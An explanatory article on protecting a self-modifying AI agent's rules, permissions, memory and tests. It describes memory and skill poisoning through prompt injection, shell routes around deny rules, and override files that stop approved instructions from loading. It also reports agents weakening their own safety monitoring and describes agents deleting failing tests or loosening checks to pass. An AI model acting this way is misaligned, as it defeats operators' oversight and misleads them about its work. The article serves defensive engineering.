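# Keeping an iterating agent's rules intact when it can edit the files it runs on

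## What an iterating agent loads and how its rules can be lost

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it read and write files, run shell commands and fetch web pages. That program, the harness, assembles the model's input, calls the model in a loop and carries out the actions (tool calls) specified in its output. A language model on its own keeps no record of earlier conversations, so agents for long-running work store instructions, notes and settings in files, which the harness loads when the next run begins.

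Each run of an iterating agent starts from files that an earlier run could have changed. This saves people from explaining the same project every time, but it also lets the agent edit its own rules. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared such agents with operating systems, which share out a computer's files and memory among programs and keep those programs from interfering with one another. They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, looked for a counterpart of each in current agents, and judged 65 to be missing, most of them protections. They note that memory and configuration files load at the start of every session and that the agent can write to them.

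### One cycle of a coding agent

Suppose a company puts a coding agent in charge of routine maintenance on a software repository. Every night the agent starts, takes a ticket from the queue, edits code, runs the tests, writes a few notes and exits. Five things on disk affect what it does the next night.

| Part | What it holds in the example | How it affects the next run |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Build commands, conventions, and rules such as "ask before adding a production dependency" | The harness places the text in front of the model |
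| Settings file | Lists of commands the agent may and may not run | The harness checks tool calls against the lists |
| Memory file | The agent's own notes on the project and on corrections it has received | The harness loads the beginning of the file |
| Skills folder | Procedures for particular jobs, such as publishing a release | The model reads a procedure when a job calls for it |
| Test suite | Programs that check whether the code works | The share of tests that pass is the agent's score |

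Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with a fresh context window (the text the model can see at one time). The harness fills it from instruction files named CLAUDE.md, which people write, and from MEMORY.md, an index of notes that the agent writes for itself. According to Anthropic, the harness loads each main instruction file whole, up to 4 MiB, but only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the memory index, whichever comes first. It reads permissions from separate settings files.

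The model then outputs a request for a tool call. The harness checks the request against the settings and executes it, and the result is added to the context for the next call to the model. Some of these tool calls write files. Most of what they write is code and some is notes, but Claude will also add a line to CLAUDE.md if a user asks. The agent thus has legitimate write access to its own instructions, because its normal work requires it. When the run ends, the context disappears, and the next run starts from whatever is on disk.

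In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) define self-state as the files that, when changed, can influence an agent's future decisions, its use of tools or the knowledge it retains, regardless of their filenames. By this definition, even the test suite counts once its results guide later runs. The model's weights would also count if the agent could retrain its own model, but in the running example the vendor holds the weights.

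### Rules, permissions and goals

An operator who wants the agent to "stay as approved" may want any of three things, and they come apart easily.

Rules are text that the model reads. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". The harness delivers it as a user message and the model tries to follow it, but Anthropic does not guarantee strict compliance, especially when instructions are vague or conflicting.

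Permissions are settings that the harness enforces. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks a tool, an ask rule makes the harness stop for confirmation, and an allow rule lets the call through without approval. According to Anthropic, the harness evaluates deny rules first. A sample settings file from Anthropic allows the project's test command and denies the download program curl and any reading of the file where developers keep passwords. An operator could instead write "never read the password file" in the instruction file, but that would work only as long as the model complied. A deny rule holds whatever the model decides, provided the check covers every way of reaching the file. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI and found that a file write refused by the file tool could go through the shell instead.

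Goals are what the agent pursues and the criteria for scoring its success, and no single file holds them. In the example, they are partly in the ticket, partly in the instruction file and largely in the test suite. If the agent deletes a test that keeps failing, its score goes up. The rules and permissions are unchanged, but the next run works towards something slightly different from what the operator wanted.

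### Three routes by which they are lost

An outsider can plant text that the agent saves, usually through indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions into a web page, a document or a tool's output, and the model acts on them because it has no reliable way to tell instructions from data. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who has no access to the machine, only to material that the agent reads. In the running example, a third-party library's documentation might include a claim that maintainers of projects like this one have waived the dependency check. The agent records that as a fact about the project. The next day's run finds it in the memory file among true notes, in the same format and with no record of its source. Security engineers call this general pattern the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks authority tricks a program into misusing its own. Self-state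 makes the attack persist across runs, so it has to succeed only once.

An agent can also edit a rule without any outsider's involvement, during an ordinary task, because the rule blocks the result it is working towards. If told to get a failing build to pass, it may loosen the check that fails, or add an entry to the allow list so that a blocked command will run. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases, disclosed by OpenAI on 20 October 2026, in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Chen and colleagues' definition of a self-state attack excludes such cases because it requires an attacker, and a defence that looks only for planted text will miss them.

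The slowest route has no culprit and no bad edit. Many harmless changes add up. Suppose line 195 of the memory index records that nobody may touch the payments service in the last week of a quarter. Six useful notes inserted above it push that line past the 200-line limit, and the successor starts without it. Claude Code does respond to an overgrown index: it tells the agent to rewrite the file, merging or dropping stale entries. But then the agent chooses what counts as stale. Instruction files have a milder version of the same trouble, because beyond about 200 lines, Anthropic warns, they may reduce adherence. Codex has a hard limit. As OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* sets out, the harness joins instruction files from the top of the repository downwards and stops adding them once the total reaches 32 KiB by default. A general file that grows by a paragraph a month can therefore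 crowd out the specific one beneath it, which nobody has edited. (Conduct can drift through accumulated experience too, even with every rule in place.)

### Principals, digests and signatures

Operating systems control who may write to a file by checking each request's principal, the account or identity under which the request arrives. But agents usually run under the account of the person who started them. Li and colleagues state that the agent has no principal of its own. The operating system therefore can't use the principal to distinguish the operator's changes to the instruction file from the agent's.

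Chen and colleagues give this a compact form. Let $a$ be a write that an attacker induced and $\ell$ a legitimate update to the same file. Let $\pi_O(x)$ stand for everything that a given security mechanism observes about an operation $x$: the principal, the file, the kind of operation and some metadata such as size. The trouble arises whenever

$$\pi_O(a) = \pi_O(\ell).$$

A policy that decides on this input alone must either block both writes or allow both. This is why file permissions alone cannot separate good edits from bad ones in a file that the agent is supposed to edit. The result does not apply to attacks that resemble no legitimate update, or to mechanisms that inspect the content of the write, which use more information than $\pi_O$ contains.

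Another kind of check, on the file itself, uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing one character gives an unrelated one. Different files with equal digests must exist, since there are more possible files than digests, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. Trying files at random would take about $2^{128}$ attempts to find any matching pair, and about $2^{256}$ to match one particular file. The smallest edits Chen and colleagues consider change four bytes or fewer, which is enough to flip a setting from false to true. Comparing digests detects such an edit as reliably as it detects a complete rewrite.

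An operator can therefore list the approved digests in a manifest and compare the files against it later. But a digest doesn't show who computed it, so an agent that can write to both the file and the manifest can make any change to the file and then update its digest to match.

Digital signatures are used to check who signed a file. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes a signature from the private key and the file's digest, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. Producing a signature that passes this check is infeasible without the private key, so a valid signature shows that someone able to use the key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show that the signer read them, and an agent that can call the signing program can produce a valid signature itself.

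### Four tests of "intact"

A rule, permission or scoring test is intact only if the file that holds it is the approved one, is the current version, was the one loaded, and governs what happens. A file can meet any one of these conditions and fail the next.

The simplest condition is approval, which means that the file's bytes match a version the operator accepted. Comparing the file's digest with one from a manifest the agent can't change shows whether they match. An instruction file with a planted sentence fails this check.

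It is easy to forget to check that an instruction file is current. Last spring's file, which predates the operator's rule on dependencies, still has a valid signature, so anyone who copies it over the present file restores outdated rules without forging anything. This is the hostile form of rollback. To detect it, the operator needs a record, kept outside the file, of which version is the latest.

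In each directory, Codex first looks for AGENTS.override.md and, if that file has content, ignores the AGENTS.md beside it. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if there is no project CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or above it. In both products, creating a file can therefore stop an approved one from loading, even though the approved file's digest still matches the manifest. Chen and colleagues point out that removing read permission can have the same effect, because some loaders treat an unreadable file as missing. A check on loading therefore has to look for files that should not be there as well as check the expected ones.

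OpenAI suggests confirming what Codex loaded by asking it to summarise its current instructions. This can catch a misplaced file, but it is weak evidence because the answer comes from the model whose instructions are in doubt. The harness's own log is better evidence. Claude Code can run an operator's script that records which instruction files it loaded, when and why. An outsider can rely on such a record only if the agent cannot rewrite it, and Li and colleagues observe that an agent's transcript is commonly stored in files that its own tools can modify.

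A program can check from a file's bytes whether it is approved, current and loaded, but not whether it governs what the agent does. Even if a rule passes all three checks, the agent may follow a contradictory line in another file instead. According to Anthropic, Claude may pick one arbitrarily when two instructions conflict. A deny rule may also cover the file tool but not the shell. Neither problem changes a file's digest.

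### The reference monitor

At least for permissions, there is an old standard for what makes them effective. It comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study concentrated on the "malicious user", who has legitimate access to the system and can write programs on it, rather than on outside intruders. An agent with write access to its own files is in much the same position, whether or not it is malicious.

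Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a grid, with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and the permitted actions, such as reading or writing, in each cell. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because otherwise the programs it checks could alter it. It must always be invoked, so that no program can reach a file without being checked. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works in every case. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) equates being small enough with being provable.

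Anderson applied these conditions to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, and it failed them. Most of the system ran with memory checking suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would have meant verifying between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which was far too many.

Li and colleagues find that rules in a prompt meet none of the three conditions, because the model may not follow them, text from outside enters the same context and can override them, and nobody can verify in advance what a neural network will do with them. Checks outside the model can do better, but being outside the model is not enough to meet the conditions. In the running example, the harness consults the deny list before each tool call, which is the right place for a monitor. But if the agent can edit the settings file, the check is not tamper-proof, and if the shell can write where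 the file tool may not, some writes bypass the check.

Anderson concluded that any program for which checking is suspended becomes part of the security apparatus, so it must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Engineers call this apparatus the trusted base, meaning the components that must work correctly and stay out of the agent's reach for a guarantee to hold. If a harness leaves the shell unchecked, its trusted base includes the shell and every command the agent can run there.

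## Sorting the files by who may change them

To keep the trusted base out of the agent's reach, the operator needs a list of what the agent reads and what it can write. For every item that a successor (the next run or version of the agent) will load, the operator records who can change it and what a bad change could do, then assigns it to one of three classes. The agent may read frozen files, but only the operator may change them. The agent may propose changes to files in the approval class, and a change takes effect once someone else accepts it. The agent may change freely writable files as it works.

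### Taking the inventory

The running example began with an instruction file, settings, memory, skills and a test suite, but most installations have more. Hooks are scripts the harness runs at fixed moments, such as before each tool call. A schedule starts the agent at night and may contain jobs the agent added. Tool servers are separate programs that offer the agent extra tools, and their tool descriptions go into the model's input. Environment variables are named values that a program inherits from whatever started it, and in some harnesses one of them sets the folder the settings load from. Saved transcripts matter if a run can resume an earlier session. The model's weights belong on the list even though the vendor holds them, because a new model version can change the agent's conduct while every file on the operator's machine stays the same.

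A test runner usually has its own configuration file, which is easy to overlook, and one line there can exclude a test as effectively as deleting it. The list also needs the paths where the harness would look for files that don't exist yet, since a new override file can displace an approved one. Tracing which paths the harness tries to open at startup and comparing them with the documentation can reveal forgotten items.

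The record of who can change each file has to cover every possible route, including the shell, regardless of what the agent is supposed to do. Write access to a folder also counts, because it is usually enough to replace a file inside.

Li and colleagues' October 2026 comparison of agents with operating systems gives reason to test this rather than assume it. Of 116 mechanisms, they found 65 missing from agents, including any notion of read-only configuration. Another 11 had carried over essentially intact, 14 had changed their meaning, and 26 gave protection that depended on the model's compliance or on a check that another route avoids. Most of these verdicts (84) rest only on analysis of documentation and design, and experiments tested only 25. The experiments confirmed 16 of those, made 7 more precise, and changed 2 from "missing" to "present but weak".

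In one experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether agents could write to their own settings files. They ran Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in three permission modes: the default, an "edits" mode for routine file changes, and a "bypass" mode that skips approvals. All three agents wrote to their settings files in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI could also do so in edits mode. Each combination of agent and mode gave the same result in all five runs. Li and colleagues showed only that the files were writable, not that the harness then adopted the new settings, and they limited their results to particular product versions, a single model and runs without an interactive user. The maintenance agent in the running example also runs without an interactive user every night, and bypass mode is tempting because nobody is awake to answer approval prompts.

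Other experiments add the user-level memory file and the session transcript to the list. The memory file sits outside any one project, so an inventory that covers only the repository will omit it. In all three products, a note that the agent wrote to this file loaded in every project. Deleting the note left a copy in the session transcript. When Li and colleagues added a forged record to a transcript and resumed the session, all three harnesses passed the record to the model as a user message in all 24 runs.

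### Assigning the classes

An item should be frozen if changing it could give the agent more authority, weaken a check on the agent or alter how the operator scores the agent. It belongs in the approval class if changing it would alter how later runs work and the agent's job regularly produces such changes. It can be freely writable only if the operator could accept the worst content anyone might put there.

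Each item must also be at least as hard to change as whatever it controls. Suppose the frozen settings file names a hook script in a folder the agent can write to. The agent could change the hook by rewriting the script, without touching the settings, so the script has to be frozen as well.

The table applies these rules to the maintenance agent, which starts out under the operator's own account.

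| Item | Who can write it now | What a bad change could do | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the instruction file | Operator, agent | Remove the rule on new dependencies | Frozen |
| Build commands and conventions in the same file | Operator, agent | Give later runs a wrong command | Approval |
| Settings, including allow and deny lists | Operator, agent | Unblock a command | Frozen |
| Hooks and the scripts they call | Operator, agent | Switch off a check or a log | Frozen |
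| Harness program and its plugins | Operator, agent | Remove every check at once | Frozen |
| List of tool servers | Operator, agent | Add a tool or a misleading description | Frozen |
| Schedule and environment variables | Operator, agent | Start runs in a looser mode or with other settings | Frozen |
| Skills, both text and scripts | Operator, agent | Run hostile code during a release | Approval |
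| Memory: observations about the project | Operator, agent | Mislead later runs | Freely writable |
| Memory: contacts, destinations, standing permissions | Operator, agent | Send data to the wrong place or excuse a forbidden step | Approval |
| Saved transcripts | Operator, agent | Insert a forged user message | Frozen, or never resumed |
| Acceptance tests and test-runner configuration | Operator, agent | Raise the score without better code | Frozen |
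| New tests that the agent adds | Operator, agent | Pass without checking anything | Freely writable, but outside the score |
| Model weights | Vendor | Change conduct throughout | Frozen, with a fixed model version |

The second column is nearly the same in every row because the agent has no principal of its own. Sorting the files does not change that by itself, but it defines what the write barriers will later have to enforce.

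The agent's job includes writing tests, so freezing the whole suite would stop useful work. The operator can instead freeze the acceptance tests that produce the score and let the agent add others, which count only after approval. Starting every run afresh is simpler than protecting saved transcripts.

Plugins are in the strictest class because they run inside the harness process with its privileges. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 adversarial tasks on three agent platforms with five models. On platforms without added hardening, malicious plugins succeeded every time, whatever the model. A hardened platform cut the overall success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, partly by removing features such as plugins that come bundled with skills. An operator who doesn't need an item can also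 remove it, and then it no longer needs to be on the list.

### Why memory is not harmless

Memory may not belong wholly in the freely writable class, even though notes grant no permissions. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured how false notes affect OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer with full access to the system. Their test agent ran on a Mac Mini with working connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and the local file system.

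Wang and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios in which the agent would do something harmful, such as sending out customer records, issuing refunds without review or deleting its own workspace. They tested each model on 88 cases: the 12 scenarios with nothing planted, and 76 variants with poisoned material in the agent's memory, its skills or the "identity" files that hold its persona, its owner's profile and its operating rules. Each attack first planted the material and then, normally in a new session, made a request designed to trigger it. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took harmful action without asking for confirmation, so a clarifying question counted as a successful defence. They checked the outcomes against outside evidence, such as an email arriving at its target, and averaged the results of five runs.

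| What was poisoned | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 24.6% |
| Memory | 89.2% | 83.3% | 80.8% | 44.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity files | 85.4% | 75.4% | 63.1% | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| Skills | 88.5% | 71.5% | 57.7% | 55.4% | 68.3% |

Memory poisoning had the highest average success rate of the three kinds of poisoning. In one case, a planted note falsely described batch refunds as an established habit. Without the note, the agent treated a batch of refunds as a significant financial step and asked first. With it, the agent issued the refunds without confirmation after an ordinary-sounding request for the usual refunds. The agent had permission to issue refunds in both cases, but the note removed its reason to ask.

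The memory row mixes two methods, because half of its cases planted the false context in a single conversation without touching a file. The results for the memory file alone are worse. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 accepted every false note, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 98.3% and Opus 4.6 accepted 75.0%. Once the note was in the file, the harmful action followed in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. For Opus 4.6, the figure was 80.0% with a note in the file and 40.0% when the same kind of claim appeared only in the conversation. Writing the claim to a file seems to have made Opus 4.6 more likely to act on it.

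These rates don't transfer directly to a coding agent. Wang and colleagues tested one platform with cases that security researchers designed by hand. They sent their prompts over Telegram, a channel that owners use, so the models may have accepted false notes more readily than they would have from a web page. Newer models may resist better. But the comparison with the unpoisoned baseline holds for every model tested, so memory can't be treated as harmless. The maintenance agent's frozen permissions have to be tight enough that the operator could tolerate a run in which every freely writable note was false. If a false contact or standing permission could do too much damage, that kind of entry needs approval, which is why memory has two rows in the table.

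A skill's description and its scripts need to be treated separately. Opus 4.6 acted on text planted in a skill's description in 3.3% of cases, but a harmful script inside a skill succeeded in every case because the agent ran it without inspecting it. A model's ability to spot suspicious instructions gives little protection against code it never reads, so whoever approves a skill has to review its scripts as software.

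### What it costs to guard every note

The obvious response is to put all of memory in the approval class. Wang and colleagues tried something close to this. They added a passage to OpenClaw's operating rules telling the agent to show its owner any change that could affect later sessions and wait for approval before writing it. They then sent the agent two matched sets of prompts, the attacks on memory and identity files and legitimate requests such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details.

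The average share of attacks that reached the files fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. The share of legitimate updates that reached them fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 blocked every attack but wrote fewer than 1% of the legitimate updates. Opus 4.6 accepted 3.2% of the attacks and 10.0% of the legitimate updates. Sonnet 4.5 accepted a larger share of the attacks (16.8%) than of the legitimate updates (13.2%).

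This "file protection" was only an instruction to the model; nothing in the operating system or the harness stopped a write. The instruction itself sat in AGENTS.md, one of the files it was meant to protect, and the successful attacks show that the model did not always follow it. The 5.0% therefore measures how these models behaved under these prompts. An enforced barrier would hold even when the model tried to write to a protected file.

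Wang and colleagues conclude that current models cannot reliably tell malicious changes from legitimate ones, but their test is weaker evidence for that than it appears. The agent had instructions to hold back all new preferences, contacts and procedures, and the legitimate requests consisted entirely of these. A model that obeyed perfectly would have written none of them until the owner replied, so many of the "blocked" updates may have been waiting for an answer. The experiment does measure what is lost when everything requires approval and no approval arrives, and a nightly agent would suffer that loss in full. Leaving ordinary observations freely writable, and requiring approval only for entries that name a recipient or excuse a restricted action, would keep most of the benefit of memory.

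### Two older models of integrity

Computer security has two well-known models for deciding who may change what. Kenneth Biba set out one of them in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). It gives every file and every running program an integrity level, which stands for how far others may rely on it. Let $I(s)$ be the level of a program $s$ and $I(o)$ the level of a file $o$. The program may write to the file only if

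$$I(s) \geq I(o).$$

For reading, the strict version of the model requires $I(o) \geq I(s)$, so a program never takes in anything less reliable than itself. A gentler version, the low-water mark, allows the read but then lowers the program's level to

$$\min\bigl(I(s), I(o)\bigr).$$

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to agents. Once the model has read untrusted data, its level drops and it may not authorise an action that requires a higher level.

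Suppose frozen files have level 3, approval files level 2, and both memory and outside text level 1. The maintenance agent starts a run at level 2, so it can read the frozen rules but not write to them. Under the strict version, it could not open a third-party library's documentation, which would make it useless for much of its work. Under the low-water mark version, it can open the documentation, but it then falls to level 1 and may write only to memory from then on. The next night's run loads the memory file at startup, so it drops to level 1 before it sees its first ticket. If the model is followed literally, this agent can write only to the freely writable files and somebody else has to make every other change, which is roughly what the three classes prescribe.

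Likewise, an agent's summary of an untrusted web page is no more trustworthy than the page itself. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agent memory, a derived entry takes the lowest authority among its inputs, and only the owner can raise that authority.

Levels record where information came from, not whether it is right. *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, points out that a program can introduce bad information without having read any, whereas it cannot leak a secret it has never read. An agent that has read only frozen files can still write down a wrong conclusion, or loosen a test because the build keeps failing.

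*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) draws on business practice to argue that ranked levels are not enough to describe integrity. Its model controls how changes are made. A clerk can post ledger entries only through a procedure that keeps the books balanced, and different people order goods and approve the payment. For the maintenance agent, the equivalent would be a small "add note" tool that records the date, the run and the source and cannot alter existing notes. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents read, also separates duties in its governed mode by requiring a version's author and publisher to be different principals. The program that changes a document's status enforces this rule, so a faulty user interface cannot bypass it. The rule would give little protection if the agent ran under the operator's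 account, because author and approver would then appear to be the same principal.

Clark and Wilson's approach also relies on checking records against the world. *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge text on their model, gives the example of a stock list, which a company can check by counting the stock. Some of an agent's notes can be checked this way, such as a note about how long the test suite takes, which anyone can time. But only the owner can confirm a note that they prefer a certain backup address. Wang and colleagues make the same point about planted trust, where a stated preference, unlike a fabricated fact, can't be compared with external evidence.

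Both models fail when one file holds both rules and notes. Biba's model gives the file a single integrity level. If that level is high, the agent cannot record what it learns, and if it is low, the rules are trusted no more than the notes. In Clark and Wilson's model, an "add note" procedure can check an entry's form, but it cannot reliably distinguish an observation from a new rule when both are written in ordinary English. The remedy is to put rules and notes in separate files before applying either model.

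### Splitting a mixed file

The operator reads the old instruction and memory files sentence by sentence and asks what a later run would do differently if the sentence were false. If the run would do something it otherwise may not do, or skip a check, the sentence is a rule or a permission, even if it reads like a fact. The files in the running example might contain these lines.

| Existing line | What it does | Where it goes |
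|---|---|---|
| Ask before adding a production dependency | Restricts the agent | Frozen rules file, with a matching rule in the settings |
| Nobody touches the payments service in the last week of a quarter | Restricts the agent | Frozen rules file, moved out of memory |
| Run the linter before committing | Sets a working practice | Conventions file, approval class |
| Send crash reports to the platform team's address | Names a recipient | Contacts file, approval class |
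| The integration tests take about twenty minutes | Reports an observation | Memory, freely writable |
| The maintainers have waived the dependency check | Claims a permission | Nowhere until the operator confirms it |

The line on the payments service could fall off the end of the memory index when the agent inserted new notes above it. Moving it to a frozen file that the harness loads whole prevents this. The line about a waiver is the kind of entry an attacker would plant, so it should not be kept after the split merely because it was already in the file.

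Some sentences need to be split. "Skip the integration tests, since they take twenty minutes" combines an observation, which can stay in memory, with permission to leave out a check, which only the operator can give. References between the new files also need checking. If the frozen rules file contains the line "follow the release steps in the notes", the agent can still change those steps by editing its notes. The steps have to move to the approval class or into the frozen file.

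Keeping the rules in separate files lets the operator restrict writing and compute digests for the rules alone. Once a run starts, however, the harness puts the rules and notes into the same context. Wang and colleagues tested how well written rules work there by adding safety principles to OpenClaw's operating rules, including one to confirm before acting on external systems, and attacking Sonnet 4.5 again. Poisoned memory still led to harmful action in 55.0% of cases, down from 89.2%. The operator can therefore better enforce the written rule on dependencies by adding an entry to the frozen settings that makes the harness require approval before any install command. A false note about a waiver could still persuade the model to request an installation, but the installation would need approval.

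## Blocking, detecting and undoing writes with operating-system controls

Sorting the files into classes protects them only if something enforces the classes. The operating system can do this well because every write passes through it, including writes from shell commands that bypass the harness's own checks. It can block a write, report it, or keep an older copy of the file so that someone can undo the change. Chen and colleagues measured how well Linux does each of these against self-state attacks.

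### The test set-up

The tests begin after planted text has fooled the agent, so the agent attempts every harmful operation from its own unprivileged account. The results therefore don't depend on how well a particular model resists such text.

The agent, openclaw-core, is a lightweight program that loads its memory, instructions and configuration from files laid out like OpenClaw's. Chen and colleagues gave it four workloads with different write patterns: coding exercises from a public benchmark, research questions with source documents, operations work in which the agent configures itself, and everyday file chores. They recorded 236 normal runs, using 176 as examples of normal activity for the detectors and the other 60 only to count false alarms. Those 60 runs covered 20 scenarios, each repeated three times. The agent changed its self-state in 32 of the runs and left it alone in 28.

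The researchers classified attacks by target (memory, instructions or configuration), by what happens to it (modification, addition, deletion or loss of access) and by the size of the change. This gave 23 possible combinations and 43 concrete operations. Of their 55 attack runs, 35 used a poisoned message, file or tool output, and the model then saved the malicious content itself. In the other 20, the researchers deleted files or changed permissions directly from the agent's account. Those 20 runs show how Linux handles such operations, but not whether anyone could trick a model into performing them.

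In a test before the defences were compared, Linux logged all 16 combinations of four kinds of change and four kinds of file. The failures described below are therefore not due to missing records.

### Same input, same decision

When a harmful write $a$ and a legitimate write $\ell$ look the same to a control, it has to treat them alike, and this holds for alarms as well as for blocking. A detector computes some score $f$ from its observations $\pi_O$, and equal inputs give equal scores:

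$$f(\pi_O(a)) = f(\pi_O(\ell)).$$

This is true of any $f$, so a cleverer detector working from the same information doesn't help.

Some arithmetic shows what this can cost. Suppose a share $q$ of attacks look exactly like a random sample of legitimate updates, and the detector flags a share $p$ of legitimate updates. It then also flags a share $p$ of the lookalike attacks, so even if it catches all the others, its overall catch rate is at most

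$$(1 - q) + qp.$$

If 40% of attacks are indistinguishable from legitimate updates in the information a detector uses, and the operator tolerates alarms on 5% of legitimate updates, the detector can catch at most 62% of attacks.

The argument is almost self-evident as logic, but how much it matters depends on how many real attacks the control cannot distinguish from legitimate updates, which only experiments can settle. Attacks on frozen files don't pose this problem, because the agent has no legitimate updates to make there. The agent's later behaviour may also reveal an attack, and a designer can supply the control with more information. Chen and colleagues suggest limiting updates to a set phase of the run, granting finer-grained authority over particular files, or using a trusted update broker, a separate program that makes the changes for the agent. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues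 (2026) propose an operating system that would judge each action against a task declared in advance instead of against file rights.

More information helps a control distinguish a legitimate write from a poisoned one only if that information differs between them. A note that the integration tests take twenty minutes reads the same whether the agent timed them or a web page planted the figure, so a control that checks only the note's content can't distinguish the two cases. *AgentKernel* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a file through the proper interface, but with content derived from a poisoned memory entry. Checks on individual requests to the operating system cannot detect this. Detecting it requires a record of where the content came from, or a comparison with the facts.

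### Blocking writes

Chen and colleagues tested prevention by protecting one file, MEMORY.md, in five ways and trying to alter it from the agent's account with six operations. The last three controls in the table rely on rules that the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces in addition to ordinary file permissions.

| Control | How it works | Operations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file owned by the agent's account | The file's permissions forbid writing | 3 of 6 |
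| Read-only file owned by the administrator | The same, but the agent can't reset the permissions | 4 of 6 |
| Immutable flag | The kernel refuses changes to the file until an administrator removes the flag | 6 of 6 |
| AppArmor | An administrator defines what a program may touch, and the kernel holds the program to it | 6 of 6 |
| Landlock | A process gives up access rights for itself and for every process it starts afterwards | 6 of 6 |

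Ordinary permissions don't fully protect a rules file, because the agent can still write to the folder and so can replace or remove the file. An operator who marks the file read-only and tests only direct writes would wrongly conclude that it is safe.

The researchers then had the same account make an update that the operator had approved. The immutable flag, AppArmor and Landlock blocked that too, because nothing in the request distinguished it from an attack. This is a serious problem for memory, since a memory file is useless to an agent that can't save what it has learned. For the frozen class, the operator wants all of the maintenance agent's writes blocked, because the agent is never supposed to change its settings or acceptance tests.

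The operator still has to be able to edit the frozen files, so the agent needs a separate account. That account must not have administrator rights, because an agent with them could remove the flag or the profile.

This was a small test, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that it covers every way Linux might let a file change. But the kernel applies fixed rules and should produce the same result each time, so a few trials are more informative here than they would be for a statistical detector.

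Landlock suits agents particularly well because a process can add restrictions to itself but never remove them, and every process it starts afterwards inherits them (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). A small launcher can therefore restrict itself and then start the harness. Any shell command the harness runs inherits the same restrictions, which closes the gap that Li and colleagues found between the file tool and the shell.

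A few details decide whether the barrier is complete:

- Landlock does not restrict access to files that a process opened before the restriction began, so the launcher must not hand the harness any open frozen files.
- It does not govern changes to permissions. In the six-operation test it still stopped an overwrite that followed a permission reset. But an agent that owned a frozen file could still keep it from loading by making it unreadable, so the file should belong to another account as well.
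- A grant on a folder covers everything beneath it. If the agent may write anywhere in the repository, it can create an override file at the top. Granting only the source and test folders prevents this, provided the frozen acceptance tests are stored elsewhere.
- Older kernels support less of Landlock, and the earliest versions cannot stop a program from emptying a file.

Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever protections the running kernel supports. This is sensible for software that people will install on many different machines. But an operator who relies on Landlock to prevent changes to an agent's rules would do better with a launcher that does not start the agent when a needed protection is missing.

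Ready-made sandboxes need the same scrutiny. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands. The agent's file tools, hooks and tool servers run outside it. Anthropic also offers a beta sandbox runtime that encloses the whole process. In a project's top-level directory, it blocks writes to the version-control hooks, the list of tool servers, the folders for custom commands and agents, and shell startup files.

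But Claude Code also needs write access to its own configuration folder in the user's home directory. Anthropic warns that the operator's write grants still include other paths that the harness loads configuration from. Unless the operator explicitly denies those paths, a sandboxed session can leave behind hooks, permission rules or tool servers that take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch. This matters more for the maintenance agent than for someone who uses the tool for one session, because the agent launches again the following night.

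On Linux, the runtime also builds its list of forbidden paths only at launch, so the list omits the configuration files in any repository the agent clones during the run. If the operator's settings file is missing from its default location, the runtime still starts, using strict built-in limits, so starting without an error does not show that the operator's settings loaded.

### Detecting harmful writes

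The agent's memory has to stay writable, so another option is to let the agent write and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Chen and colleagues compared nine detectors. AIDE compares the state of files before and after a run and reports any difference. Falco applies fixed rules to system activity. STIDE learns which sequences of six system calls (requests from a program to the kernel) occur in normal runs and flags any sequence it hasn't seen.

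The others included statistical methods that look only at the size and timing of writes. One of these scores each write $e$ by how far it lies from the average of normal writes to the same kind of file, in standard deviations:

$$\text{score}(e) = \max\left\{\frac{|s(e) - \mu_s|}{\sigma_s},\ \frac{|q(e) - \mu_t|}{\sigma_t}\right\}$$

Here $s(e)$ is the change in the file's size and $q(e)$ is the logarithm of the time since the last such write. The $\mu$ and $\sigma$ terms are averages and standard deviations from normal runs, and a score of 2 or more raises an alarm. The researchers also trained a decision tree, which sorts runs by a series of yes-or-no tests on similar features.

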